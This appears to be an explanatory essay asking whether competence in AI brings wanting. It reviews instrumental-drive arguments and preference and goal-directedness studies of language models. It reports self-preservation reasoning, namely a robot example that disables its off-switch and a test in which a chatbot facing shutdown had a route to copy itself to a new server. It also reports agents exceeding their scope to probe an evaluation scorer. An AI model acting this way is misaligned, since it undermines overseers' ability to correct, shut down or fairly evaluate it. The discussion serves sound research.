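Anyone who thinks this difference matters to agency has a reason to want more than a profile of what the system can do. But the difference would not help predict how either agent would behave before the money ran out. A client who wanted to know whether the agent would cut corners when short of money would have to test how it responds to a low balance, and could do so by showing it a false one.

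## Does competence bring wanting?

An AI agent that guarded its bank balance would look as if it wanted to stay in business. Many people would expect any machine clever enough to run a business, prove theorems or work alone for hours to want something, because the clever animals they know all want things. A crow that can solve puzzles also gets hungry, defends its nest and flees from hawks.

### What animals can't tell us

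Natural selection may have produced both competence and drives in animals. It favored those that survived and reproduced, which takes an appetite for food and some skill at getting it. Similarly, if every good shot you had ever met learned to shoot in the army, they would all know how to march too. But the army taught them both skills, so you couldn't infer that someone who learned to shoot at a sports club can march.

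Studying animals cannot show whether competence by itself brings wanting or whether selection produced the two separately. Both hypotheses predict that every competent animal will have drives, so finding drives in more species does not favor either one. Their predictions differ only for competence that arose in some other way, such as by training a network.

The fact that competent animals have drives is also little evidence that wanting goes with competence, because all animals seem to have drives. Even nematodes learn to avoid food that has made them sick. Wanting would go with competence only if less competent animals had fewer drives or none.

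Another possibility is that drives are part of what makes animals competent. A hungry animal keeps trying after a failure, and natural selection may have favored hunger partly for that reason. If so, training a machine to succeed at hard tasks might unintentionally produce something like wanting. Evidence from animals can't settle this either, because this hypothesis also predicts that competent animals will have drives.

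### Steering, preference and felt need

The word "wanting" covers at least three things, and an argument about one of them may not apply to the others:

- Steering is behavior that heads for the same outcome when conditions change. A chess engine steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Dung allows that a system with minimal goal-directedness has "wants" in this sense.
- A preference is a stable ranking of outcomes that guides choices in different situations. Someone who prefers tea to coffee chooses it at home and in cafés, and might walk a little further to get it.
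- Felt need is the experience of lacking something, as in thirst or craving.

What people crave can differ from what they prefer to do. Someone recovering from flu may eat without appetite because she prefers to get well, and a former smoker may crave cigarettes while avoiding every shop that sells them.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can reasonably attribute beliefs and desires to language models if they understand these states in an undemanding way. It recommends much more caution about conscious experience. Behavior can therefore be fairly direct evidence of steering and preferences, but felt need is a kind of experience, so it is harder to infer from behavior.

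### Intelligence without instincts

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear power-hungry machines confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence helps a creature reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Human goals come from natural selection, a competitive process that machines have not gone through.

LeCun and Zador (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, made the same argument by comparing intelligence to horns, which can help an animal win fights but don't give it the urge to dominate. In their view, AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

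On this argument, machines can steer but will not come to prefer survival or power for its own sake. LeCun and Zador support it with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance. These are good counterexamples to the idea that intelligence makes animals domineering. They don't count against a link between intelligence and wanting in general, because an elephant with no wish to dominate still wants water.

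Machines are better evidence. AlphaZero became a superb Go player without hunger, fear or any human games to imitate, so evolved drives aren't necessary for steering toward a goal. It has also shown no sign of preferring to stay switched on, but it could hardly show such a preference when it has information only about the board.

### How wanting could return

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which can't play when it is off and would play better with more computing power. He expected such tendencies to appear unless designers took steps to prevent them.

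The reasoning works even for ordinary goals. Suppose a robot can deliver one parcel an hour for ten hours and chooses whatever it expects will get the most parcels delivered. It estimates a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off before it delivers anything. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver 0.8 × 10 = 8 parcels. If it spends the first hour disabling the switch, it will deliver 9. It therefore disables the switch, although survival is not part of its goal.

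If disabling the switch took three hours, the robot would deliver only seven parcels, so it would leave the switch alone. It would do the same if a replacement robot were ready to deliver all ten. An animal that fears death doesn't usually stop fearing it because another animal could do its work. Omohundro's "drives" therefore last only as long as they serve some other goal, which makes them a matter of steering.

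Designers could also change the goal so that a day on which the owner switches the robot off counts as a complete success. Leaving the switch alone would then score 10 and disabling it 9. The philosopher Maarten Boudry relies on this kind of design in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026). According to the summary in Human Progress's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, he thinks Omohundro's kind of argument treats AI too much like an evolved organism, because people can give a well-designed system goals that are conditional and under outside control.

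This is a fair answer for a robot whose goal someone wrote down. It is less reassuring for a network, because developers can't write goals into its weights. They can only reward behavior and hope the network acquires the condition along with the goal.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that when developers reward success on hard tasks, they strengthen whatever leads to success, including a tendency to persist and look for ways around obstacles. For example, an agent that gives up when a file is missing will receive less reward than one that searches for a copy. Developers who wanted only competence would therefore also get a system that steers toward outcomes. This argument applies to machines the idea that drives may help make animals competent.

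Soares and Yudkowsky mean that such a system would behave as if it wanted things, whether or not it felt anything. Their argument doesn't establish what the system would steer toward, especially if Turner is right that reward need not become the goal. Developers can also reward an agent for stopping when it lacks permission. The argument that training produces steering is therefore stronger than the argument that the steering would have no limits.

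Training can favor other tendencies too, such as the craving for users' approval that Karpathy describes.

Wanting could also come from human writing. LeCun and Zador reasoned that AI never went through natural selection. But the people who wrote its training text are products of natural selection, and their writing is full of characters who fear death, seek revenge and plead for their lives. A network that predicts this text well may produce similar behavior when its input resembles such a story, in which case evolved drives would have affected it indirectly.

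This makes language models an imperfect test of the common-cause explanation. If a theorem-proving model resisted shutdown, it might do so because competence brings wanting, or because it learned from stories in which people resist death. A capable system trained without human text would be a cleaner test, but the best-known ones, such as AlphaZero, are confined to games.

Instructions can also make a system act as if it wants to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which a chatbot faced shutdown. The researchers had told it to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email explaining that the shutdown would end this work, and information about how it might copy itself to a new server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded that chatbots "want to survive like we do", but a system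 without any survival instinct could copy itself to follow the instruction, or because escape was the obvious next event in the story.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates steering from competence by testing how fully models use their abilities to reach a given goal. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, or about 0.9 cm for a 9 cm block. Averaging nine measurements of that block reduces the typical error to about 0.3 cm.

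The researchers also tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only task. From these errors they simulated the tower it could have built if it had measured just as carefully in the larger task. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would give a 17 cm one. If the model builds a 16 cm tower, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A clumsy system can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

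Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, but it did no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build.

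Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though they stayed well below what it could have achieved. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that their scores reflect something fairly stable about them.

These results count against the idea that an ability automatically comes with a tendency to use it. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued goals given in the prompt. Developers may have trained some models to finish quickly or write briefly, and a model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing one of those goals instead. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal saving energy. The models are also old, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies.

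*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent kept pursuing its goal when conditions changed. The agent handled changes that left the task equally difficult, as well as tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals influenced its behavior, so it met the definition of steering only in some conditions.

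In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond their assigned scope. METR investigated the largest incident and inferred that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how an evaluation's scorer worked. That would be steering connected with their assigned task, and such steering doesn't require a drive to survive.

### Do their choices form a stable ranking?

The best-known evidence for preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favors it. Because choices vary, each utility has a mean and a variance:

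chance of choosing x over y = Φ((mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The utilities predicted choices better for larger models. These models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

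Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

Critics soon objected that the answers depended on how the question was worded. When it made clear that the people would otherwise die, GPT-4o's preferences among nationalities became much weaker. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika's own comment that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He suggested that the two sets of results could be a model's snap values and its considered ones. But a preference isn't very stable if a few sentences of reasoning can remove most of it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raised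 a similar worry that surveys of models' cultural values may reflect the survey's design more than the model.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether the preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should normally prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes, added three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with the same 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

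| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than Mini with and without it. This is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with size. However, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which newer generations of models departed less from rational choice.

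The pass rates understate the models' coherence, because one small dip anywhere in the series counts as a failure. Seven versions have six steps between them, so if each step independently had a 95% chance of keeping the right order, a model would pass about 74% of the comparisons (0.95^6). Mini's result with reasoning could therefore come from reversals at only one step in 20. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 without reasoning would reverse about one step in seven, which is harder to dismiss.

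Inconsistent choices might also come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses each of these three a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

A system might make each choice by following one of three rankings (ABC, BCA or CAB), picked at random with equal odds. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Together these choices form a cycle, though none of the rankings contains one.

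Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven models with publicly available weights. In one set of moral dilemmas, a model had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but had a strong tendency to choose the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that random noise around one ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies they measured, and that several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than one did. On the dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

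One suggestion is that a model may contain several value systems learned from different writers. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, but several rankings were also needed to explain some models' answers to factual questions. Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which of two atoms has the longer half-life required about four and a half rankings, which different values can't explain. The model may use different rules of thumb on different occasions, and it might do the same with moral questions.

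### Do preferences affect the work?

Psychologists often measure how much an animal wants a food by how hard it will work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a similar test on seven models. They first repeated the choice experiments and confirmed that the answers were coherent. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

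They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome.

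The judges favored work done for the preferred outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, which was indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. But when the prompt urged the model to do its best, the judges favored the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work and the judges could recognize it.

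The models might have ignored the offers because they were obviously hypothetical. But when success would fund a harmful cause, the judges preferred the work to work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, so the models didn't ignore every offer. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid such causes, which may explain the effect.

Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Together, these experiments suggest that a model's ranking can guide what it chooses or recommends without motivating it to do better work, which makes it a preference only in a fairly thin sense. Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the most advanced models, which might show a stronger link between preference and effort.

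We can't predict from competence alone which preferences a model will have, or how stable they will be. Mini's choices were more coherent than those of the larger GPT-5.4, and models that wrote competent essays didn't write better ones for outcomes they had ranked highly. To find out whether a particular model prefers to avoid shutdown, we have to test that preference in several settings, including some where the model must give something up to act on it.

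### Would any of this feel like something?

Zhou and Ackerman suggest that if preferences don't motivate models, the feelings that would accompany such motivation in humans may be absent too. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. A person can care deeply about a charity without writing a better essay for it, and a model might write better essays for its preferred cause without feeling anything.

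Models' statements about themselves are also hard to use as evidence. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL says "I'm afraid, Dave" while an astronaut disconnects it. Boudry notes that HAL may only be performing fear. A language model trained on descriptions of the scene could produce the same words in similar circumstances, whether or not it felt afraid.

Explaining where a model's words came from doesn't prove that it lacks the feeling, since people also learn to talk about fear from others. But people have other evidence of fear in one another, such as a racing heart and a similar nervous system. On the view that an organism's needs come from maintaining itself, current models also lack the kind of body that could need anything.

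Developers could test whether a model's talk of feelings is imitation by training a capable model on text that never describes fear, pain or craving. If it still invented a way to describe something like fear when it faced shutdown, imitation would be a much less likely explanation. But the model could still be tracking a threat to its goal without feeling anything.
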